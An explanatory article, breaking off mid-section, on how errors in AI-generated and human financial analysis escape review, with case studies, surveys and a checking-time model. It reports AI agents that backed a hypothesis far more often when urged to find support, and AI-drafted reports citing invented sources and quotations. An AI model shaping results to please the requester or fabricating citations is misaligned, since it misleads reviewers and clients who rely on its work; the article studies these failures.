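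Human analysts disagreed in similar ways long before AI agents could do this work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for other players to almost three times as high.

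The question itself may have caused some of the spread in results. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites a later analysis that found the teams analyzing the football data had interpreted their question in four different ways. In a study of immigration and welfare with 73 teams, researchers couldn't trace about 95% of the variation in results to any decision they had identified, even with every team's work to examine.

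Analysts don't always disagree this much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same brain-imaging data, and at least 80% of them agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about groups of people. Agreement was higher for hypotheses with strong support in earlier research.

Researchers can use AI agents to repeat such studies thousands of times. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the football data. An AI auditor rejected a third of them as invalid, but the conclusions of the rest still conflicted. For a question about television news and political views, the accepted analyses showed effects in opposite directions.

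The wording of the request also changed the results. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and urged others to search hard for supporting evidence. The agents urged to find support backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible had only a modest effect. Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief was enough to shift the results clearly, perhaps because their agents tried many models before choosing one. A manager who asks an AI to show that a project is profitable may therefore get a more favourable analysis than one who asks whether it is profitable, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the request wouldn't know which was asked.

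A reviewer who saw only one report could check every calculation in it and never learn that a different choice of measure gives the opposite answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks large American companies and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. Both answers can be true, because the share price also changed. If the price doubles and the number of shares traded falls by 40%, the dollar volume rises by 20%.

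Running the analysis again may not reveal the choice either. According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), an AI can give different results even with the same settings, so a second run sometimes exposes an assumption. But a model can also make the same choice almost every time. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who ran only the OpenAI agents would see near-perfect agreement and might conclude there was no choice to make. All 150 Claude agents estimated change by fitting a straight trend line, whereas 58% of teams in the human study that Gao and Xiao built on used a different approach, although the wording of the agents' instructions may have favoured a trend line.

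Agents agreed much more closely when the question left less room for interpretation. The typical Claude agent and the typical OpenAI agent both found that the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell narrowed by 6.2% a year. This fits the finding that agents do well on long financial tasks with explicit rules. A loan schedule with every term specified has far fewer hidden assumptions than a demand forecast.

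Published estimates often come with a confidence interval, a range that reflects uncertainty from sampling but not from the analyst's choices. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed AI review. The middle 95% of the results covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval. A reviewer who treats the printed interval as the whole uncertainty would be far too confident.

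### Choices that look routine

Assumptions that authors discuss may be safer than those they don't. Gao and Xiao used AI agents to test ten published studies, mostly in business and finance. The agents listed alternative ways to do each analysis, rejected those they considered invalid and calculated 1,755 versions of the results. Many of the choices that most affected the conclusions, such as rules for cleaning the data and decisions about which groups to compare, got little or no discussion in the articles.

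In five of the ten articles, the authors made a specific claim about one of their choices that their data did not support. In one article, the authors wrote that the results were similar without a certain group of cases, but when the agents removed that group, the effect fell to almost zero. But when authors identified an important choice and gave reasons for it, the choice often held up.

These results depend on which alternatives the agents considered reasonable. A model from another company repeated the exercise and reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten studies. Still, if the pattern also holds for business models, a reviewer who works through the modeller's list of stated assumptions is checking the ones least likely to be wrong.

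## What has got past review in practice?

Official inquiries and published corrections provide the best evidence of how an organisation with deadlines, lawyers and a stake in the answer comes to approve a wrong number. Experiments can measure what reviewers miss, but they can't show how that approval happens. Three of the best-documented cases predate generative AI. The clearest recent case involving AI-generated work is a group of mathematical proofs.

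### A risk figure that fell by half

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The office had to keep its value at risk below a limit. Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, in this case on about one trading day in 20. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a business school case study, the office exceeded its limit on four days in a row that January. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its value at risk appeared to fall by half.

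The new model estimated risk from past changes in credit markets. To express a change as a proportion, the modeller meant to divide the difference between the new rate and the old one by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. In January 2013, JPMorgan's task force concluded that the error had probably halved the volatility in the model and so lowered the value at risk.

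The bank's Model Review Group approved the model before anyone used it. The task force found that the group had done little back-testing, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened. The investment office had pressed for a quick decision, and the group may have overlooked operational flaws as a result. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes a US Senate investigation, which found that the model had untested components, relied on data that staff uploaded by hand each day, and was run by the man who had developed it.

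The risk figure halved overnight, which should have made reviewers suspicious, but the office expected a lower figure because it believed that the old model overstated its risk. It also discounted later warnings. In April the spreadsheet failed to register a loss of about $400 million on the day it happened. Staff fixed that error but treated it as a one-off and didn't look for others. A senior risk manager in the office also dismissed a separate risk model's estimate that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which was close to the eventual total.

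The bank re-examined the new model in May, after the losses had mounted. It went back to the old one and then found the division error. Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012) quotes a Financial Times report that the bank restated the office's value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The division error may not explain the whole difference, because the new model was supposed to give lower figures anyway.

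The bank's report blamed the trading loss only partly on the spreadsheet, as Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) notes. The traders and their managers disregarded several other risk limits in the same months. Still, with the right formula, the office would have found it harder to stay under its limit while the traders added to their positions.

### Five missing countries

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared government debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies since 1946. Growth averaged −0.1% when debt was above 90% of a country's annual output, and about 3% or more when debt was lower. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the 90% threshold when arguing for spending cuts.

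Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the averages for a course assignment and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet, where he saw that the averaging formula stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. He and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published the finding in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013).

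Two choices about the data mattered more than the famous formula error. Some early high-debt years were missing for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Reinhart and Rogoff also gave every country the same weight, however many high-debt years it had. The country averages in Herndon's paper let readers undo the problems one at a time.

| Version of the calculation | Average growth when debt is above 90% |
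|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| With the five countries restored | 0.3% |
| With the missing years also restored | 1.9% |
| With equal weight for each year instead of each country | 2.2% |

Correcting the formula adds only about a third of a percentage point. New Zealand shows why the other two choices had such a large effect. With its earlier years missing, the country had a single high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (the spreadsheet had 7.9%). That year counted as much as 19 British years in which growth averaged 2.4%. The other six countries in the published figure averaged 1.2%, and including New Zealand lowered the average to −0.1%.

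Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error and published a correction. They defended the weighting and said the missing years were not yet in their dataset when they wrote the paper. They also pointed out that growth was still slower at high levels of debt. Herndon's figures also show slower growth, at 2.2% above the 90% threshold and 3.2% just below it, but no collapse. In Panko and Halverson's terms, the short formula was a Eureka error, which Reinhart and Rogoff conceded as soon as they saw it. The weighting was closer to a Cassandra error, because economists could go on disagreeing about it.

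The paper had received little formal review because it appeared in a conference issue of the *American Economic Review*, whose papers didn't go through the journal's usual refereeing. Many economists read it over the next three years, but the error was in a spreadsheet they didn't have.

### A rail contract without inflation

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin, the existing operator, to run the West Coast trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. A company can win such a contract by promising large payments in later years, then go bankrupt before it has to make them. To protect itself, the department required each bidder's owners to commit to lending the train company money if it ran short. Riskier bids needed larger loans.

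Officials calculated the size of these loans using a model built for another purpose. Its results were in real terms, so they left out future inflation, but the officials treated them as cash amounts and made the loans too small. If prices rise by 3% a year, something that costs £100 million today will cost £147 million in 13 years.

Sam Laidlaw, a businessman who led the official inquiry, found this error and several failures in how the department had run the competition. The award had passed through the department's committees, but nobody had properly checked the model for its new use. The committee that set the loans had also gone against the guidance given to bidders by departing from the model's figures, setting £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin. The bidders couldn't have spotted the inflation error because the department had not given them the model.

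Reading the formulas would have helped little here, because a formula in real terms can be correct and the mistake was to use its result as if it were in cash terms. To notice that, a reviewer had to ask what the model was for and what units it used, as with the buried assumptions described earlier.

The errors came to light because Virgin took the department to court, and officials found them while preparing their defence. The government cancelled the competition on 3 October 2012. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more, and the government ordered a review of how every department checks its models.

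### One sign error in three proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

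Errors can compound in a proof as they do in a financial model. Suppose an argument needs two terms to cancel, as in 5 − 5 = 0. If the minus sign should have been a plus, the terms add up to 10, and every conclusion that relied on the zero is no longer supported. The two dependent papers could have failed even if every step of their own was correct. To find the error, someone reviewing only those papers would have had to check the construction they borrowed.

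OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Some changes repaired proofs or corrected statements, others clarified assumptions and dependencies, and one updated an old citation. Within a day, the company had withdrawn or changed 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. That isn't an error rate, because some changes were minor and nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day.

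Much of the review took place after publication. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would correct errors, or withdraw papers it couldn't repair. A group of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work. Early publication still helped in this case, because readers had less than a day to rely on the three results. When a company sends a faulty valuation to one client, far fewer readers can catch the error.

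### Invented sources and wrong figures

The best-known failures of AI-assisted consulting involve citations, not calculations. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report that had cost about A$440,000 (US$290,000). Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The government said that the report's findings and recommendations stood.

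The opinion article *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) cites recent failures to control hallucinations (content that an AI invents) at large firms as support for wider concerns about AI in auditing. These failures show that a draft with obvious faults can get past a large firm and its client, but they are little evidence of how often wrong calculations get through. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but an outsider usually needs the model, the data and several hours to show that a forecast is wrong.

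A false citation can also affect a calculation. Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, and in November 2025 a local news outlet reported that some of the papers the plan cited didn't exist. The plan used some of these to support conclusions about which measures were cost-effective. Deloitte said it stood by its recommendations. When a calculation relies on a source like this, nobody can trace the input, and the result is unsupported even if it happens to be right.

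An early public case dates from February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot. The chatbot summarised a quarterly report by the clothing company Gap and gave the operating margin (the share of sales left after operating costs) as 5.9%. The margin in Gap's report was 4.6%. Microsoft had chosen the example for its launch, and Dmitri Brereton, an independent engineer, found the mistake within a week by reading Gap's report. The chatbot was far weaker than today's systems, and its error was in reporting a figure, not in building a financial model. Cases in which an AI agent's wrong valuation or forecast reached a client are much harder to document, even though agents now regularly make such mistakes in tests.

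### What finance staff and executives report

Surveys suggest that errors in AI-generated work get past reviewers fairly often. The highest figure comes from Macabacus, which sells finance teams software for building models and presentations. In its survey, 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, while the other 38% were confident that none had (Randall, 2026, *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*).

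Macabacus surveyed its own users, who work in investment banking, private equity, corporate finance and advisory firms. It has about 75,000 users, but that is not the number who replied. They may use AI more than other finance staff do. The company has an interest in the result, and its marketing chief responded to the findings by saying deal teams need guardrails.

Many of the 62% were guessing. Randall writes that 46% of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", which would be 29% of all respondents. The figure may instead be 46% of all respondents, which would leave only 16% who said they knew of an error.

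Even if every answer were right, 62% would be the share of people who had at least one error in a year, not the share of work that contained errors. If each person sends out 200 pieces of work a year, an error in one piece out of 200 would be enough for about 63% of them to have sent at least one. If each person sends only 20 pieces, it would take an error in nearly one in 20 to produce about the same figure. The 62% also counts a wrong label on a slide the same as a wrong valuation.

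The 26% figure, from a separate survey of executives, has a somewhat firmer basis because it concerns errors that somebody had found, although the executives were reporting them from memory. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. The figure also depends on how hard the auditors looked, since a company that never audits its AI output has no detected errors to report. A rise in the figure could therefore mean better checking.

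*1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) apparently covers the same survey, but according to its headline, the errors reached "external audiences". That is a stronger claim, because an error in a board paper may never leave the boardroom. The 84% in Gaetano's headline is the share of executives who trusted AI to be accurate. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 10% of the executives trusted AI's accuracy and also knew of an error that had got through.

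A larger survey, run for IBM by the polling company Censuswide in September 2026, questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. This result depends heavily on the wording, because "AI-related incident" can include problems other than wrong figures, such as data leaks. An incident can also reach a board because managers reported it, which is a sign that somebody caught the problem. Of the organisations that had such an incident, 40% changed their AI policy in response.

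In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates, who often produce the drafts, said that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors who often review those drafts. The reviewers' doubts could make them more careful, but Panko's students showed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

### How the errors came to light

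In the three older cases, the people who approved the work did not expose the error. JPMorgan looked again because it was losing money, the transport officials looked again because they had to defend their decision in court, and Herndon had a course assignment. Each worked through the calculation in detail, for a reason the original reviewers didn't have. Herndon and the transport officials also had to account for a particular number, which is more demanding than deciding whether a number looks acceptable.

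Access to the original calculation mattered as much as a motive to check it. The rail bidders didn't have the department's model, and readers of Reinhart and Rogoff's paper didn't have the spreadsheet. Herndon could tell that something was wrong by recalculating the averages from the inputs, but he needed the original file to find the formula that left out rows. A client who receives an AI's forecast as a PDF or a slide can't see the calculation behind it either.

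The errors were simple. A careful reader who knew what the formula should do and checked the right cell would have caught two of the three older ones, a sum in place of an average and a range that ended five rows early. Reviewers' failure to catch them probably had more to do with where they looked than with how much they knew.

The JPMorgan case fits the common suggestion that errors survive because they give a welcome answer, since the investment office wanted a lower risk figure and got one. The other cases support it less. The transport officials had no obvious wish for smaller loans, and Reinhart and Rogoff would have reported slower growth at high debt even without the spreadsheet error.

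### Why known failures are a poor sample

Four or five cases can show how errors escape review, but not how often, because successful catches rarely leave a public record. When a reviewer finds a wrong discount rate, the modeller fixes it and nobody outside the team hears of it. Suppose reviewers at one company catch 900 of 1,000 errors, and reviewers at another catch 100 of 200. Both miss 100 errors, so the two companies' lists of failures could look identical, even though the first company's reviewers catch 90% of errors and the second's catch only 50%.

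Most errors that get past review don't become known. To come out, an error usually has to be large, and someone needs a reason to investigate and access to the workings. Then the organisation has to admit it, or a court, a parliament or a journalist has to reveal it. JPMorgan's faulty formula became public because the bank lost $6 billion. If the traders' positions had made money, it might have stayed in use for years. Private companies have little reason to announce a mistake they find in last year's budget.

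Errors that are easy to prove also get more publicity. A wrong sign, a formula range that is too short or a fake reference makes a clear story, and the people who made the error can hardly deny it. An overly optimistic growth rate seldom makes such a story, because the modeller can blame events. Most of the natural errors that Aurigemma and Panko studied were planning errors, so the famous cases probably make escaped errors look more mechanical than they are. A company that designed its reviews around the famous cases would check ranges and signs carefully, but might still miss the misread instructions and poor judgment typical of the strongest AI agents.

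## What does checking cost, and when does it pay?

A detailed check would probably have caught most of the errors in these cases, but it takes hours of skilled work, and companies use AI largely to save that time. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to find an error, how common errors are, and what happens if reviewers miss one.

### Measured review times

The best measurements come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which compared AI drafts with experts' own work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and others in the same occupation checked the estimates. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess finished work, as recorded by software.

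GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than an expert. But an expert who reviews every draft spends 113.5 minutes on each task, including the wait. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every draft were perfect, the expert would finish only 3.6 times faster than without AI. Instant drafts would raise that limit only to 3.7 times.

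Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the task from scratch in the other 61% of cases. The average time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the task takes an average of 2.6 drafts and 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred in only one comparison in eight, this approach requires about eight reviews per task and takes more than twice as long as working without AI.

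The 1.12 figure is probably too low, because a draft can lose the comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only those drafts, at most 18% of all drafts, the figure would be about 2.2.

Newer models need fewer repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert in 84.9% of comparisons. That score includes ties, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%. Putting it into the same formula, with GPT-5's drafting time, gives a gain of 2.3 times with one draft and 3.0 times with repeated drafts. Better models can bring the gain closer to 3.7 times, but not above it unless review becomes faster.

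The 109 minutes is only a stand-in for review time. The graders compared two or more pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one, but they didn't have to find every error. The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every bad draft, and it leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake. At the same 27% of working time, reviewing the largest spreadsheet task in Poeltl's tests would take about nine hours, within the 2 to 16 hours that Chaning-Pearce expects most reviewers to have.

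### What people report

Estimates of checking time vary widely between surveys. For *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, Permenter and Bindels (2026) surveyed 2,275 finance leaders on behalf of the market research company IDC, with sponsorship from the accounting software company Sage. Respondents reported spending an average of about 12.9 hours a week checking output from AI or other automated systems. Permenter and Bindels calculated this average from the midpoints of time bands, and some respondents may have counted their whole team's hours. Respondents also said that about 26% of the time AI saved went on working out how it had reached its results, including what it had assumed.

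Office workers in general report much less. In Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia said AI saved them 11 hours a week but they spent 6.4 hours making it usable. Only 2.2 of those hours went on supervising its output, while 1.7 went on fixing mistakes and 2.3 on giving the AI background information. Glean sells AI software for workplaces. TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers* describes a survey by Foxit, another software company, in which executives spent four hours and 20 minutes a week validating AI output and workers spent three hours and 50 minutes.

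These numbers come from surveys that rely on people's memories, which may be unreliable. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* quotes Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the Glean study, as saying that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools. Lijo cites an experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers' own estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

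The surveys also can't show whether people checked enough, because someone who skips the review reports a large saving and little checking time. In Glean's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain, and 12% said they had knowingly delivered output they believed was wrong.

### The price of a wrong answer

Lijo compares two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' reports, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the reports, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six minutes, which saves 28 more minutes but leaves somebody else to deal with the two wrong figures.

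Lijo divides the time AI saves per task by the extra errors that escape per task to get a break-even time per error. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks, the break-even time is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The AI is worth using if dealing with an escaped error later takes less time than that.

An experiment with consultants provides real numbers for this calculation. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 373 Boston Consulting Group consultants a spreadsheet and interviews with insiders at a company, and asked which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4 (the April 2023 version), and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing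 prompts.

| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

On this task, the third group saved 11.5 minutes per person but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 people, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo each extra wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). For the group with GPT-4 alone, the limit was about 49 minutes (6.8 ÷ 0.139). A company that put its marketing budget behind the wrong brand would lose far more than that.

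The 48 minutes is a rough figure. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the third group's accuracy, its break-even point could be anywhere from 33 to 83 minutes. The researchers also designed the task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary work with GPT-4 and even weaker evidence about current models. In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Those with AI worked faster and did better work, so there was no extra error to account for.

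A reviewer might not have easily caught the wrong answers. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation out of 10 for how coherent and persuasive it was. The average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the introduction. Even among wrong answers, those written with AI scored higher.

Nobody has measured what an error that gets past review usually costs. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* gives one rough figure, from a survey of 1,150 American employees about low-quality AI content from colleagues. Respondents said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance. That covers the recipient's time but not the loss if nobody notices the problem, as when a buyer pays 19% too much for a company.

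Errors that get past review also do more harm when a team has no time to spare. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which these errors come back as correction work, and compares it to a road where traffic flows smoothly until it becomes too dense and then slows sharply. Suppose an analyst with a 40-hour week uses AI to cut the time for a report from four hours to two. A manager might then assign 20 reports a week instead of ten. If one report in ten comes back and takes ten hours to fix, corrections add 20 hours of work, and the analyst falls further behind every week. The analyst could keep up with about 13 reports a week, which is still more than the ten possible without AI.

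### How long to check

Lijo also offers a simple model of how long a reviewer should look for an error. It needs four quantities:

- q, the chance that the draft contains an error
- k, the average time it takes to find an error that is there
- R, the time it takes to repair an error found in review
- c, the time an escaped error costs later, often to somebody else

If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

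1 − e^(−V/k)

The constant e is about 2.718. The formula describes a reviewer who, until they find the error, is equally likely to find it in every minute. Each minute of review adds less to the total chance of finding the error than the one before. With a k of 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding it within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

The spreadsheet experiments fit this curve well. Panko's students found 63% of the errors in 45 minutes, which implies k was about 45 minutes. The curve then predicts 51% after 32 minutes, and the group that could stop early found 52% in an average of 32 minutes. Two points from one set of experiments can't confirm the formula, but they give a plausible value of k for a small spreadsheet.

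Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it can be expected to save more than a minute later. At the start, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is about q/k, and finding it saves c − R. Checking therefore pays only if q × (c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means that q has to be above this threshold:

q* = k / (c − R)

As the reviewer keeps looking without success, an error becomes less likely and the expected saving from another minute shrinks. It falls to exactly one minute when V reaches the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

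V* = k × ln(q/q*)

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend 5 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.0085), or about 12 minutes, on each. Checking, repairs and escaped errors then take about 18 minutes per draft on average, compared with 60 if nobody checks.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Drafts with an error after review |
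|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column stays the same until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold. A reviewer who follows the rule stops checking when the chance that the draft still contains an error has dropped to 0.85%. With a better AI, they reach that point sooner, so the company saves time but uses just as many faulty drafts. The final work improves only when the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

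Making errors easier to find shortens review and leaves fewer faulty drafts. If k falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, for instance because every figure links to its source, the best checking time for a 10% error rate drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts still faulty after review drops from 0.85% to 0.42%.

Higher stakes justify more checking, but the best checking time grows much more slowly than the stakes. If an escaped error wastes 1,000 hours instead of ten, the best checking time for a 10% error rate rises from 12 minutes to 35. Under the formula's assumptions, 35 minutes is enough to find all but about one error in 1,200. No reviewer in the spreadsheet experiments came near that rate, so a company with this much at stake would need more than a longer review by the same person.

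For a financial model, k is likely to be much longer than 5 minutes. The most accurate agent in Poeltl's tests got at least one answer wrong in 55% of the Hard tasks. With that error rate, Panko's k of 45 minutes and the same costs as before, the threshold is 7.6%. The best checking time is about an hour and a half, which would still leave an error in 7.6% of the workbooks. A real workbook with hundreds of formulas would take longer to search than the students' spreadsheet, so both the best checking time and the share of workbooks left with an error would be higher.

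The rule works only if the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong, and people often trust a draft too much. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. In Lijo's example, they check for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of the drafts they pass are faulty. Even after counting the time saved on checking, the company loses about 34 minutes per draft because of the extra errors. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times as common as they are wastes only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume it is high.

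### Where the model breaks down

Lijo's model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. Calculation chains often contain several, so a reviewer who stops after finding one may leave others. The model also assumes that every repair leaves the draft sound, which is false when a reviewer corrects only one of two offsetting errors.

The main result can hold even when a workbook contains several errors. Suppose there are three, each takes an average of 5 minutes to find regardless of the others, and each wastes 600 minutes if it escapes. The best checking time rises to 29 minutes, but the expected number of escaped errors stays at 0.0085 per workbook. In a real chain of calculations, though, the errors interact. One wrong input can hide another, and two escaped errors may waste little more time than one if the client has to redo the whole valuation anyway.

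A bigger problem is that reviewers can't find some errors however long they look. For example, someone who doesn't know how companies manage their debt won't notice an unused credit line. Suppose the reviewer can't recognise half of the AI's errors. If 10% of drafts contain an error, 5% contain one the reviewer can't recognise, and about 0.85% contain one the reviewer could have found but didn't. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the final work does improve, because the share of drafts that are still faulty after review falls from 5.8% to 1.8%.

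This version probably better describes a person reviewing a strong AI agent's workbook, since most of the agent's errors are misread instructions and poor judgment. It also means that longer reviews would help less than the formula suggests.

The exact results also depend on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the share of faulty drafts after review no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. In another variation, where the reviewer stops as soon as they find an error, that share rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts start with an error to 0.77% when 10% do and 0.84% when 2% do. The conclusion about trust is more robust, because with any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer or lets through fewer errors than one who estimates it correctly.

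Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer but collected no data on people. It is an open question whether human reviewers still let the same share of errors through when the AI improves. They may do worse than the model predicts, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### When review can stop

Under the model, the company should stop checking if the AI's error rate is below the threshold. But the company can learn the error rate only by checking drafts. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the chance that n drafts are all free of errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a q of 0.85%, this chance falls to 5% at 352 drafts. A company that has checked 352 drafts and found no error can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%.

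The number of clean drafts needed is about 3/q*. If an escaped error wastes only two hours, as recipients of poor AI content reported, the threshold in Lijo's example rises to 4.5% and about 65 clean drafts are enough. If it wastes 1,000 hours, the company would need about 36,000.

The count is valid only if the checks would have caught any error. If the reviewer finds 63% of errors, the average in the spreadsheet experiments, some of the 352 drafts that looked clean may contain errors, and the company would need about 560 such drafts to draw the same conclusion. The drafts also have to be largely independent of one another. Three hundred monthly budgets built from one template may all be right for the same reason, so they are weak evidence of what will happen when the template changes.

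An AI that is good enough can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of 352 clean drafts in a row is only 17%. At 0.1%, it is 70%. The 352 reviews would also take about 640 hours, at the average of 109 minutes each from OpenAI's study. A company that produces thousands of similar drafts a year might recover that time, but one that builds a dozen valuations would never reach 352.

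Complex financial models still need human review, since an agent that makes an error in 55% of workbooks would usually make one by the second workbook. Review is more likely to become unnecessary for narrow, repetitive calculations with explicit rules. Finance leaders seem to agree. In interviews for Permenter and Bindels's study, they were most comfortable letting AI work alone on tasks such as reconciling accounts, where people can quickly inspect and reverse what it has done.

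When a company switches to a new AI model, it has to restart its count of clean drafts, because the earlier ones are evidence about the old model. A newer version is usually better overall, but it may be worse at a particular job, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was on Vals AI's spreadsheet benchmark. Changing the agent's standing instructions or tools can also alter its error rate.

A company also needs to check a separate set of drafts for each new kind of task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that tasks of similar difficulty for a person can be easy or hard for an AI, and that workers can't readily tell in advance which will be hard for it. A clean record on loan schedules is therefore weak evidence that the AI's demand forecasts are reliable, even if the same analyst would find both tasks routine. At 20 drafts a week, checking 352 drafts of one kind takes more than four months, and the company's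 supplier may replace the model before then.

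## What makes human checking more reliable?

Reading the same workbook for longer soon stops helping, because a reviewer can't recognise some errors however long they look. They may find those errors by using a different method. For example, in the valuation described earlier, an inflation rate of 3% instead of 2% raised the company's value from 1,821 to 2,159. The 3% could have come from a typing slip, a forecast for the wrong country or an economist's poor guess.

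### Working out the answer again

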